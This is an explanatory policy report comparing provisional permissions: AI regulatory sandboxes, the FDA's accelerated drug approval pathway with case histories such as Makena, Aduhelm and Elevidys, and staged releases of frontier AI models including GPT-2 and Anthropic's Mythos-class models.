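Two American states have similar programs for AI. Utah's, which began in 2024, lets a company agree with the state on temporary relief from particular rules while it tests an AI product. A Texas law in force since January 1, 2026 allows tests of up to 36 months. These programs are most useful where an existing rule blocks an AI product, such as a state law that reserves a task for licensed professionals.

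AI sandboxes only partly cover frontier models. The EU's sandboxes are for AI systems, so a developer could bring in a medical or hiring tool built on its model. The EU AI Act regulates the underlying general-purpose model through separate duties on documentation, testing and security, and the developer doesn't need a license before releasing it. The Utah and Texas programs are voluntary and can't waive federal law. The FCA can limit a start-up to a few hundred customers because the start-up may not trade without its permission, but the AI sandboxes can't impose such a limit on a company that may already release its model to everyone.

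## Accelerated drug approval: how provisional approvals become regular ones

Unlike a firm in the British sandbox, a company whose drug has accelerated approval may sell it to every eligible patient in the United States before showing that it helps them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used this pathway since 1992, so the outcomes of most early approvals are now known.

### Origin in the HIV crisis

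In the 1980s, trials of AIDS drugs usually waited to see how many patients fell ill or died, which could take years. In 1988 the activist group ACT UP protested to demand much faster access to the drugs. A week later, according to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*, the FDA announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses after mid-stage trials, and that companies might have to run further trials after approval.

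The drug ddI was an early test of this idea. Starting in 1989, about 16,000 people with AIDS received it before approval through a program called Parallel Track. In July 1991 an FDA advisory committee supported the drug because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The committee later saw data on the patients' health and voted seven to two to recommend approval, BioWorld reported. In December 1992 the FDA made this route a general rule.

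Some activists doubted that early access had been a good way to do research. Treatment Action Group's *Access Versus Answers*, a history by AIDS activists, argues that a much larger controlled trial would have shown ddI's benefit within six months instead of three years and made Parallel Track unnecessary.

### Surrogate endpoints and the duty to confirm

A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory or imaging measure that stands in for one of these, such as a CD4 count or the size of a tumor. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, explain that a surrogate must predict how treatment changes the clinical outcome, and that a correlation between the two is not enough. For example, yellow fingers are common among people with lung cancer, but cleaning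 them would not prevent the disease.

The FDA grants regular approval based on surrogates it considers validated, such as LDL cholesterol for heart disease. For accelerated approval, the law requires only that a surrogate be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", which leaves officials a lot of room for judgment.

In cancer, the usual surrogate is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrink or disappear. Tumors rarely shrink on their own, so a company can show without a control group that its drug has an effect. These trials are quick and small. Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*, found a median of 164 patients in the trials behind accelerated approvals from 2009 to 2018, and 520 in the confirmatory trials. But without a control group, a trial can't show whether a drug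 helps patients live longer, and it is hard to tell the drug's side effects from the effects of the disease.

When the FDA grants accelerated approval, it agrees with the company on dates for completing and reporting the confirmatory trial. The drug's label must state that the approval rests on a surrogate endpoint and may depend on confirmation. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, which widens the permission by putting it on a firmer basis. If the trial fails, the company can withdraw the drug or the FDA can force it to.

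Under FDA's *Project Confirm*, which tracks accelerated approvals in cancer, a drug with accelerated approval doesn't count as an "available therapy". Competing drugs for the same disease can therefore still use the pathway. They might not be able to after the first drug converts to regular approval, because accelerated approval requires an advantage over existing treatment.

### Gleevec, one use at a time

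The FDA approves each use of a drug separately. Gleevec, a Novartis drug for the blood cancer chronic myeloid leukemia (CML), went through the process six times. The dates come from an FDA list published by The Cancer Letter (2022).

| Use of Gleevec | Accelerated approval | Time to conversion | Confirmatory trial under way at approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CML that was advanced or had not responded to interferon | May 10, 2001 | 2.6 years | No |
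| Stromal tumors of the digestive tract that had spread or that surgeons could not remove | February 1, 2002 | 6.7 years | Yes |
| Newly diagnosed CML in adults | December 20, 2002 | 6.4 years | Yes |
| CML in children after a failed transplant or interferon | May 20, 2003 | 3.4 years | Yes |
| Newly diagnosed CML in children | September 27, 2006 | 4.5 years | Yes |
| Stromal tumors, after surgery to remove them | December 19, 2008 | 3.1 years | Yes |

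Gleevec's first approval covered patients who had few other options. By the time the FDA converted it around the end of 2003, the agency had already granted accelerated approval for three more uses, including one for all newly diagnosed adults. The permission therefore widened to new patients while its evidence was still provisional. In this case the risk proved justified, because Gleevec greatly improved the outlook for people with CML and all six accelerated approvals had become regular ones by early 2012.

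The same drug can also succeed in one use and fail in another. Trodelvy received accelerated approval for an aggressive form of breast cancer on April 22, 2020. Its confirmatory trial was already running, and the approval became regular about a year later. Its maker, Gilead, withdrew it for bladder cancer after a trial in those patients showed no survival benefit.

### How many approvals convert, and how fast

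The broadest count is *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022), by four employees of the drug company Amgen. It uses FDA records to trace all 278 accelerated approvals over those 29 years, counting each use of a drug separately. Half, 139, had converted to regular approval, in a median of 3.2 years. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 32, and the other 107 were still waiting for confirmation.

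That median covers only approvals that had converted, not those still pending, which include the slowest trials. This distorts the figures for recent years most, because a drug approved in 2020 could be counted only if it was confirmed in less than two years.

| Year of accelerated approval | Approvals | Converted by end of 2021 | Median time to conversion | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
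| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 3.9 years | 6 | 2 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 4.1 years | 12 | 3 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 2.3 years | 14 | 102 |

The drop to 2.3 years is weak evidence of improvement because 102 of the 167 approvals in that group had not yet had an outcome. The middle group is a better guide because every approval in it had at least ten years to convert. Half of its 44 conversions took no longer than 4.1 years, so only about 22 of the 59 approvals, or 37 percent, had converted by then. A patient starting a newly approved drug will probably wait longer for confirmation than the usual median of about three years suggests.

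For the same reason, it is unclear whether conversion has become faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to conversion for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years among 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). Their sample is small, but they had more than five years of follow-up for every approval, so they are less likely to have missed the slow trials.

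Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed 166 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had converted to regular approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were pending. The median time to conversion was 3.1 years, and the middle half of conversions took between 1.9 and 4.8 years.

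### How much the converted drugs help

Conversion to regular approval doesn't always mean that a drug extends life. Of the 102 confirmatory trials that Tibau and colleagues examined, 34 showed longer survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. The researchers also scored the trials on a European scale that combines survival, side effects and quality of life. Among the 98 they could score, 47 percent showed high benefit, 30 percent intermediate and 23 percent low.

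In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) found a survival benefit for 25 of the 51 converted uses first approved from 2012 to 2020, a higher share than Tibau and colleagues found. They studied newer drugs and used the latest trial results, while Tibau and colleagues relied on drug labels. Of the other 26 uses, 15 had shown no survival benefit and 11 had no clear answer yet.

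The FDA can convert an accelerated approval to a regular one without evidence that the drug extends survival. It often relies instead on progression-free survival, which is how long patients live without their cancer growing. In some rare cancers, it has accepted a second, longer measurement of the response rate, the same measure that supported the first approval. Critics object that these measures often predict survival poorly, so the evidence for a converted drug may not be much stronger than it was at first approval.

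Defenders reply that survival is an unfairly hard test. Patients in the control group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which narrows the difference between the groups. Confirmatory trials also tend to enroll people with less advanced disease, whose survival takes longer to measure. And because these trials compare the drug with existing treatment, a drug that fails to beat it may still work. These are good reasons not to treat every missing survival benefit as a failure, but they don't explain why two thirds of the confirmatory trials had no quality-of-life results, which could also have shown that patients were better off.

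### Why it matters when the confirmatory trial starts

FDA officials told The Cancer Letter that cancer drugs converted to regular approval in a median of 3.0 years if the confirmatory trial was under way at accelerated approval, and 5.0 years if it wasn't. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* gives the second figure as 4.9. Drugs that failed also left the market sooner when the trial was already under way, after 3.8 years instead of 7.3. Tibau and colleagues found a larger gap in conversion times, 2.8 years versus 5.6.

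The main explanation is that it gets harder to recruit patients once a drug is on sale. A patient who joins a randomized trial may end up in the control group, while one who stays out can get the drug from a doctor. Doctors who already believe the drug works may also think it wrong to leave the choice of treatment to chance. Companies often get around this by testing the drug in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, for whom it isn't yet approved, so the trial tests a somewhat different use from the approved one.

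Still, the two-year gap probably overstates what an early start achieves. A trial that begins two years before approval will end two years sooner than one that begins at approval, even if it recruits no faster. Companies may also start trials early for the drugs they have most confidence in. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs that later showed a survival benefit converted to regular approval in a median of 2.2 years, and the others in 3.7. Drugs with a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest safety notice, took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 for the rest. The researchers compared one factor at a time, so they can't separate the effect of an early trial from that of a better drug.

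Much of the difference in the overall figures comes from older drugs. Among uses on the FDA's list approved before 2014, the median time to conversion was 3.7 years with a trial under way and about 7 years without one. Among later approvals, it was 1.9 years and about 2.5. That last figure rests on only eight uses of five drugs, and the list leaves out uses that were still pending, so the true gap is probably larger. In 2014 the FDA published guidance that a company should have its trial running at approval, or at least have agreed on the design, which may have shortened the longest delays.

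Starting confirmatory trials early is still good policy, if only because it shortens the time patients spend on drugs that turn out not to work. Since a 2022 reform, the FDA has been able to require it.

### From HIV to cancer to rare diseases

From 1992 to 2001, 65 percent of accelerated approvals were for infectious diseases, mostly HIV. From 2012 to 2021, 83 percent were for cancer, and the total number of accelerated approvals had more than tripled.

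HIV drugs stopped needing the pathway once researchers established that the amount of virus in the blood predicts whether patients develop AIDS or die, because the FDA could then grant regular approval on that measure. This is a good outcome for a provisional standard of evidence, since later research showed that the shortcut behind the early approvals was sound. Cancer drugs have not reached that point after more than 30 years. Response rates and progression-free survival are still only weakly to moderately correlated with how long patients live, though the correlation is stronger in some cancers than in others.

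Cancer suits accelerated approval because it is always serious, doctors can measure tumors in a standard way, and newer drugs that target particular mutations sometimes shrink tumors in a large share of patients. Companies and officials have also become used to working with response rates, an example of Pierson's increasing returns, in which experience with one route makes it easier to use again.

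The FDA has also extended the pathway to rare diseases, where the evidence is often weaker. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in which the body lacks a protein called dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would need to restore dystrophin to at least 10 percent of normal to be reasonably likely to help. Patients in the trials reached less than 1 percent. The FDA applied the same legal standard it had used for HIV drugs but accepted a much weaker prediction of benefit.

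Small companies also have a financial reason to use the pathway. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The company first applied for regular approval in 2021, but the FDA refused to review the application. A second application, in 2024, also failed, and the company laid off 30 percent of its staff. The FDA suggested using the strength of a thigh muscle as a surrogate, and it granted accelerated approval in September 2025, a month after the company reapplied on that basis. Stealth had planned to pay for its confirmatory trials by selling a voucher for faster FDA review that it would receive with the approval. If the FDA requires confirmatory trials to be running before approval, a company in this position has to start them before it has the money to pay for them.

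Congress wrote the pathway into law in 1997 and again in 2012, but much of this widening came from the FDA applying "reasonably likely" to new diseases and new measures. The growth may have paused. FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* lists 12 new accelerated approvals by December 4, 2025, eight of them for cancer, compared with an average of about 17 a year from 2012 to 2021.

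### What earlier access gains and costs

The FDA states that the pathway has brought cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.1 years earlier. This appears to be the time between accelerated approval and conversion to regular approval. Treating it as time saved assumes that the confirmatory trial would have taken just as long if the drug had not been on sale. The trial might well have been faster, since patients could have got the drug only by enrolling. The activists who criticized the handling of ddI had made much the same point.

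The best-known estimate of the benefit is 263,000 years of life, from researchers at the consulting firm Evidera who combined trial results with data on how many patients used 69 cancer treatments between 2006 and 2022. *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* states that Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs, paid for the work. Patterson and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* that the estimate covers about 911,000 patients and ranges from 148,000 to 368,000 years under different assumptions. They work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies fund.

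Naci and colleagues made an independent estimate for Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65. They identified 90 cancer uses approved from 2012 to 2020, used insurance claims to estimate how many people received each drug before the approval was converted or withdrawn, and modeled how much longer those people lived than they would have on the older treatment. They estimated a total gain of 76,164 years of life among 178,708 patients. They criticize the Evidera estimate for leaving out 47 percent of eligible uses and for not explaining its patient numbers.

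The two results are closer than the argument between their supporters suggests. The Evidera figure works out to an average survival gain of about three and a half months per patient, and the Medicare figure to about five. The independent researchers found the larger gain, but they may have overestimated it because they counted any survival advantage in a trial, even one that could have been due to chance.

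The gains varied widely between uses. Three uses, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, account for 68 percent of the years gained in the Medicare study, while about 48 percent of the patients received drugs for uses that showed no survival benefit. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, compared with the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. Drugs that clearly worked tended to convert to regular approval sooner than weaker ones, so fewer patients received them during the provisional period.

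Prices do little to correct this. Companies can charge a high price as soon as a drug receives accelerated approval, and the price doesn't rise much if a trial later shows that the drug extends life. In 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, for clearing protein plaques from the brain, after its advisers had voted against regular approval. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for it. Of eight such drugs in large trials, only two have shown any sign of slowing mental decline.

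Insurers can narrow a permission that the FDA has granted. Medicare limited its coverage of Aduhelm and similar drugs to patients whose treatment would produce more evidence. Independence Blue Cross, a private insurer, announced that it would not pay for any drug during the first 18 months after accelerated approval. The policy saves money on drugs that fail, but it delays effective treatment for patients who may not have 18 months to wait.

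## Accelerated drug approval: what happens when confirmation fails or never comes

The 2022 report *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, found that companies had not finished the required confirmatory trials for 104 accelerated approvals. Of these, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between 5 and nearly 12 years late. One of the four was Proamatine, a treatment for low blood pressure that has had accelerated approval since 1996, according to Managed Healthcare Executive.

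This count covers only unfinished trials. According to HCPLive, Deshmukh and colleagues also counted trials that finished after their deadline, in a study of 177 trial requirements from approvals between 2012 and mid-2021. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported that about half were late.

The 35 overdue approvals involved 18 drugs. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs mainly for older and poorer Americans, spent more than $18 billion on these drugs from 2018 to 2021. Some of them may well work, so nobody yet knew how much of the money was wasted.

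### Why an overdue drug stays on sale

A British sandbox test ends on a set date, but an accelerated approval has no expiry date. If the company misses its deadline, the approval continues until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it. Until the end of 2022, the FDA had to explain its reasons for a withdrawal, hold a hearing if the company wanted one, let both sides present evidence and question each other, and issue a decision. The inspector general considered these steps part of the problem, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *FDA Accelerated Approval Program Is Under Spotlight Again with Makena*.

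Officials also had reasons to hesitate. A late trial doesn't show that a drug fails, and the patients taking it may have no alternative. BioPharma Dive lists some innocent causes of delay, such as the sale of a drug to another company or a change in standard treatment, which can make a trial's design out of date. But a company already selling its drug at full price has little reason to hurry, since a bad result could end its sales.

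### Makena: a failed trial and 41 more months

On February 3, 2011, the FDA approved Makena for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously had a spontaneous preterm birth. In the trial behind the approval, women who received Makena were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed or large enough to show whether their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one.

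The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. It found no significant difference in births before 35 weeks or in a combined measure of illness and death among newborns. The drug had therefore failed to show a health benefit, and the effect on early births that had justified its approval had also disappeared. In late October 2019 an advisory committee recommended withdrawing Makena, which had by then earned more than $1 billion, according to Brennan (2019), in *Makena Withdrawal?*

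The FDA took another 41 months to end the approval. Most of the dates below come from *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023).

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers recommend withdrawal | Late October 2019 | |
| FDA's drug center proposes withdrawal | October 5, 2020 | 11 months |
| Company asks for a hearing | October 14, 2020 | 9 days |
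| FDA grants the hearing | August 18, 2021 | 10 months |
| Hearing | October 17–19, 2022 | 14 months |
| Presiding officer's report | January 19, 2023 | 3 months |
| Final decision | April 6, 2023 | 2.5 months |

The company asked for a hearing within the 15 days the rules allowed. Most of the delay came during the FDA's own steps, though disputes between the company and the drug center over documents and procedure took up some of the time before the hearing.

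Makena's owner, Covis, argued that the second trial had tested the wrong women. Most of them lived outside the United States, and their risk of preterm birth was lower than in the first trial. Only 2 percent had a short cervix. The objection was reasonable because a drug can help people at high risk without showing an effect in a lower-risk group. The FDA's drug center looked for a benefit among higher-risk women in the second trial and found none. Covis then presented a new analysis in which women with a worse birth history did better on Makena. When the center applied the same method to the first trial, the pattern did not appear.

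The advisers at the hearing voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit for newborns, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective for its approved use. On April 6, 2023, the FDA withdrew approval of Makena and eight generic versions, and distributing them became illegal that day (FDA 2023). Medicaid alone had spent nearly $700 million on the drug in the four years the inspector general examined. The long procedure at least produced a full record of evidence and reasons, unlike the CFTC's one-sentence withdrawal of PredictIt's letter.

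### Aduhelm: approval without coverage

In 2019 Biogen stopped both of its large trials of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis suggested they would fail. Fuller data later showed that patients on a high dose declined more slowly in one trial but did not benefit in the other. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in June 2021, based on the drug's effect on brain plaques, and three of its advisers resigned in response.

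Accelerated approval normally allows a drug to be sold before there is clinical evidence that it works. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that, for Aduhelm, critics objected that the evidence already existed and that advisers had found it inadequate. The FDA could answer that the two trials conflicted and that a third could settle the question, but the same could be said of many drugs that fail.

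The HHS inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three of them in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* identifies the three as Aduhelm, Makena and Exondys 51, the muscular dystrophy drug. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. In two cases, it considered analyses that the company had not planned in advance, which makes it easier to mistake a chance result for a drug's effect. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.

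The FDA left Aduhelm's approval in place, but Medicare, which insures most Alzheimer's patients, narrowed the permission in practice by covering the drug only if treatment produced more evidence about it. Medicare usually covers approved drugs, and critics objected that an insurer was demanding data that the FDA had not. But the FDA doesn't consider price, and Medicare would have had to pay most of the bill for a drug with an uncertain benefit.

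Biogen withdrew Aduhelm in January 2024 after a disappointing launch and congressional inquiries, MedPath reported. It planned to stop the confirmatory trial that May and give up the license in November, according to Pink Sheet. The trial had about 1,000 patients at more than 200 sites. Medicare's restriction limited spending on an unproven drug much sooner than an FDA withdrawal probably would have. But it also reduced sales, which may have helped end the trial that could have shown whether the drug worked.

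### Elevidys: widened after a failed trial, narrowed after deaths

Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, priced at $3.2 million and made by Sarepta, which also makes Exondys 51. It delivers a gene for a shortened version of dystrophin, the muscle protein that patients lack. In June 2023 the FDA granted it accelerated approval for children aged 4 and 5 who could still walk.

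The confirmatory trial measured movement on a 34-point scale. Children who received Elevidys improved by 2.6 points and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The treated children also did better at getting up and at walking or running 10 meters, but the researchers had not designed the trial to draw conclusions from those measures. Parents and patient groups argued that such gains matter in daily life.

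The FDA agreed with them and widened the permission. On June 20, 2024, it granted regular approval for patients aged 4 and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not (AJMC, *FDA Grants 2 Approvals to Delandistrogene Moxeparvovec for DMD*, 2024). For the second group, it reasoned that the therapy works in much the same way whether or not a patient can walk (Healio, 2024). This was an argument about benefit, and it gave little reason to expect that the risks would also be the same.

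By June 2025 the FDA was investigating the deaths from liver failure of two boys who could not walk and had been treated with Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy. Sarepta suspended shipments for patients who could not walk. An adult in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus to deliver the gene, also died of liver failure. On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys and announced the same day that the company had refused. Sarepta complied within days, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025).

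The FDA had not used its withdrawal procedure, and parents who wanted the treatment protested. By July 30 the agency had recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk, after an investigation found that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to Elevidys (AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025)). Kaltenboeck and colleagues use the episode to show the trouble that abrupt action outside normal procedure can cause. But even a seven-month procedure would have been far too slow if the danger had extended to all patients.

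The FDA formally narrowed the permission on November 14, 2025, almost 17 months after widening it. The label again covers only patients who can walk, and it now carries a boxed warning about liver failure (FDA, 2025). Sarepta must also follow 200 patients for at least a year after treatment. Patients who had already received the treatment could not reverse it, whereas someone taking a daily pill can stop.

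Elevidys remains on sale for patients aged 4 and over who can walk. Sarepta (2026) reported that the drug brought in $98.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, but *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reported that its sales are falling and competitors are emerging. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* reported that in late 2025 the company was discussing a study with the FDA that might restore the use the drug had lost.

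### How quickly doctors respond to a negative trial

When the FDA withdraws approval for one use of a cancer drug, the drug often stays on sale for other uses, and doctors may still legally prescribe it for the withdrawn one. In those cases, a lack of supply can't explain a fall in prescriptions for the withdrawn use.

Hwang and colleagues followed four uses of three cancer drugs that lost accelerated approval after disappointing confirmatory trials. Their 2025 research letter in *JAMA Oncology*, summarized by Craven (2025) in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, covered 762,752 commercially insured patients. The four uses were atezolizumab for breast cancer and for urinary tract cancers, idelalisib for follicular lymphoma, and romidepsin for peripheral T-cell lymphoma.

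The negative results appeared between 12 and 113 months after approval, and formal withdrawal followed 1 to 47 months later. The table gives the changes in monthly use that Craven reports for three of the four.

| Drug and use | Change before the negative result or safety warning, per million patients | Change afterward, per million patients |
|---|---|---|
| Idelalisib, follicular lymphoma | +52 | −63 |
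| Romidepsin, peripheral T-cell lymphoma | +86 | −344 |
| Atezolizumab, breast cancer | +16 | −28 |

The researchers concluded that doctors responded quickly to the failed trials. But Craven describes the declines as following the formal withdrawals, so the figures don't show exactly how much of the change came before the FDA acted. Insurers may also have stopped paying, and the study could not separate the effects of these events. The estimate for romidepsin is particularly uncertain, ranging from 77 to 611. Patients with other kinds of insurance may have fared differently.

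Even so, doctors probably change much of their practice before the law changes, at least in cancer, where they follow trial results closely and often have other drugs to offer. If so, a late formal withdrawal does less harm than its date suggests. But doctors can't react to a trial until its results are out. In the slowest of the four cases, they waited more than nine years for them, and use of two of the other drugs was still growing when the poor results arrived.

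### The 2022 reform

After the Aduhelm controversy, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which became law on December 29, 2022. It lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting accelerated approval, and set conditions for the trial's progress, such as enrollment targets and a completion date. Companies must report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year.

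The act also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval, which it can use when a trial fails or when the company doesn't conduct the trial with due diligence. Instead of a formal hearing, the company gets a written explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a chance to appeal in writing. The public can also comment. An advisory committee meets only if the company asks for one and no committee has already considered the question.

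"Under way" could mean anything from a written plan to a nearly finished trial. The FDA proposed a definition in draft guidance in January 2025 (Al-Faruque, *Accelerated approval*, 2025). A trial would count as under way if it had a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans gave enough assurance that it would finish on time, and enrollment had begun. The FDA can make exceptions. It approved Forzinity, the drug for Barth syndrome, in September 2025, although the drug's maker did not have to begin enrolling patients until early 2026. Other guidance requires labels to describe the uncertainty about a drug's benefit.

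The new rules help most with future drugs. Requiring a trial to start before approval can't speed up one that a company agreed to run in 2012, and the faster withdrawal procedure didn't apply to Makena because the FDA had proposed withdrawing it before the act became law.

### Whether withdrawals have become faster

Kaltenboeck and colleagues reported in April 2026 that companies had contested only three proposed withdrawals. Withdrawing Avastin's approval for breast cancer took 11 months, from late 2010 to late 2011. Withdrawing Makena's took 30 months from the formal proposal. Withdrawing approval of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, took 7 months, and it was the only one of the three cases under the new law.

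This is thin evidence that the new procedure works. Avastin and Makena both went through the old procedure, and their times differed by 19 months, while Pepaxto, under the new one, was only 4 months faster than Avastin. How much effort the FDA puts into a case may therefore matter at least as much as the law.

Voluntary withdrawals are far more common and have clearly increased. Between 1999 and 2021, six cancer uses lost accelerated approval, and 25 more have lost it since. In most cases, the company gave up the approval at the FDA's request. The average time to withdrawal of a cancer use fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Like the figures for conversions, these probably exaggerate the improvement, because the slowest recent cases are not yet counted.

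The increase also began too early for the reform to have caused all of it. An inspector general's report published before Congress passed the act found that half of all withdrawals since 1992 had come after January 2021. The FDA had already begun reviewing unconfirmed cancer approvals, and it launched Project Confirm in 2021. The law may still have helped, since a company that expects to lose within months has less reason to fight, but we can't tell from the number of withdrawals how many companies thought that way.

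### The case for keeping a drug after a failed trial

A confirmatory trial can fail even though the drug works for some patients, because the trial may be too small or may include people the drug was never likely to help. Hwang and colleagues expect doctors to keep using romidepsin because the failed trial mixed several kinds of lymphoma, and there was some evidence of benefit in certain subtypes. Withdrawing approval in such a case could take a useful drug from people with few alternatives, especially if insurers then refuse to pay.

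Most of the companies, insurers, patient groups and experts whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed accepted some flexibility when results are ambiguous. They also worried about approving drugs on safety alone, as some people favor, because companies would then have little incentive to test whether their drugs work, and insurers might not have to cover the drugs.

Ocaliva shows the risk of leaving a drug on sale while its benefit is unconfirmed. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a chronic liver disease. In 2024, results from its confirmatory trial showed no reduction in deaths, liver transplants or other serious outcomes. Patients taking the drug did better than untreated patients identified from medical records, but that comparison is less reliable than a randomized trial because the two groups may differ in other ways. Some patients taking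 the drug had also suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused to convert the accelerated approval to full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025 the agency found further safety problems, and the maker withdrew the drug at its request.

Flexibility would be easier to defend if it required a new trial and set a date when the approval would lapse without good results, much like the end date in the British plan for provisional financial licenses. American law has no such automatic end. In November 2025, Sarepta published confirmatory results for two of its older Duchenne drugs. The results showed no significant difference from placebo in patients' ability to climb stairs after 96 weeks, but the company still planned to seek regular approval. Exondys 51, the first of the older drugs, has been on sale since 2016 without confirmation of its benefit. Together,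 the older drugs earned $230.6 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as Elevidys.

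## Claude Mythos and other frontier models released in stages by their developers

Sarepta could not offer its gene therapy to more patients until the FDA agreed. Developers of frontier AI models have usually decided for themselves whether to widen access, although the US government began to intervene in June 2026.

The best-known early example is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. In February OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the next two in May and August and the largest in November. OpenAI paused between releases to see whether people misused the smaller versions, and to give researchers time to study how well readers and software could recognize the model's writing. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists had already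 published their own copy of the largest version in August, so OpenAI was by then withholding something that people could get elsewhere. OpenAI also could not reverse any of the releases, since anyone could download the files and keep them.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic runs its Claude models on servers it controls or through cloud companies, so it can filter or cut off access after a release. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to break into systems or crash them.

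Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times.

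Defenders can use such a model to find and fix flaws, and attackers can use it to find and exploit the same ones. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, so it limited the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free usage. The permission was narrow, covering only these organizations and uses meant to be defensive, but it had no end date.

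On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the hard part was now checking and fixing them. This was good evidence that the model helped defenders, but it revealed little about misuse because Anthropic had picked users who were unlikely to attack anyone.

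### The condition for a general release

In April, Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to eventually make models of the same class available to everyone, once it had developed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on a less capable Opus model. Anthropic set no numerical threshold and named no outside judge, so it would decide for itself when it had met this condition.

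In its June 2 announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards of this kind. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to everyone and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic had been working on them for months, but an outsider could not have guessed from the June 2 announcement how soon the release would come.

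Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day for Glasswing members. They differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If a request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. The same happens if someone seems to be collecting answers to train a competing model, a practice called distillation.

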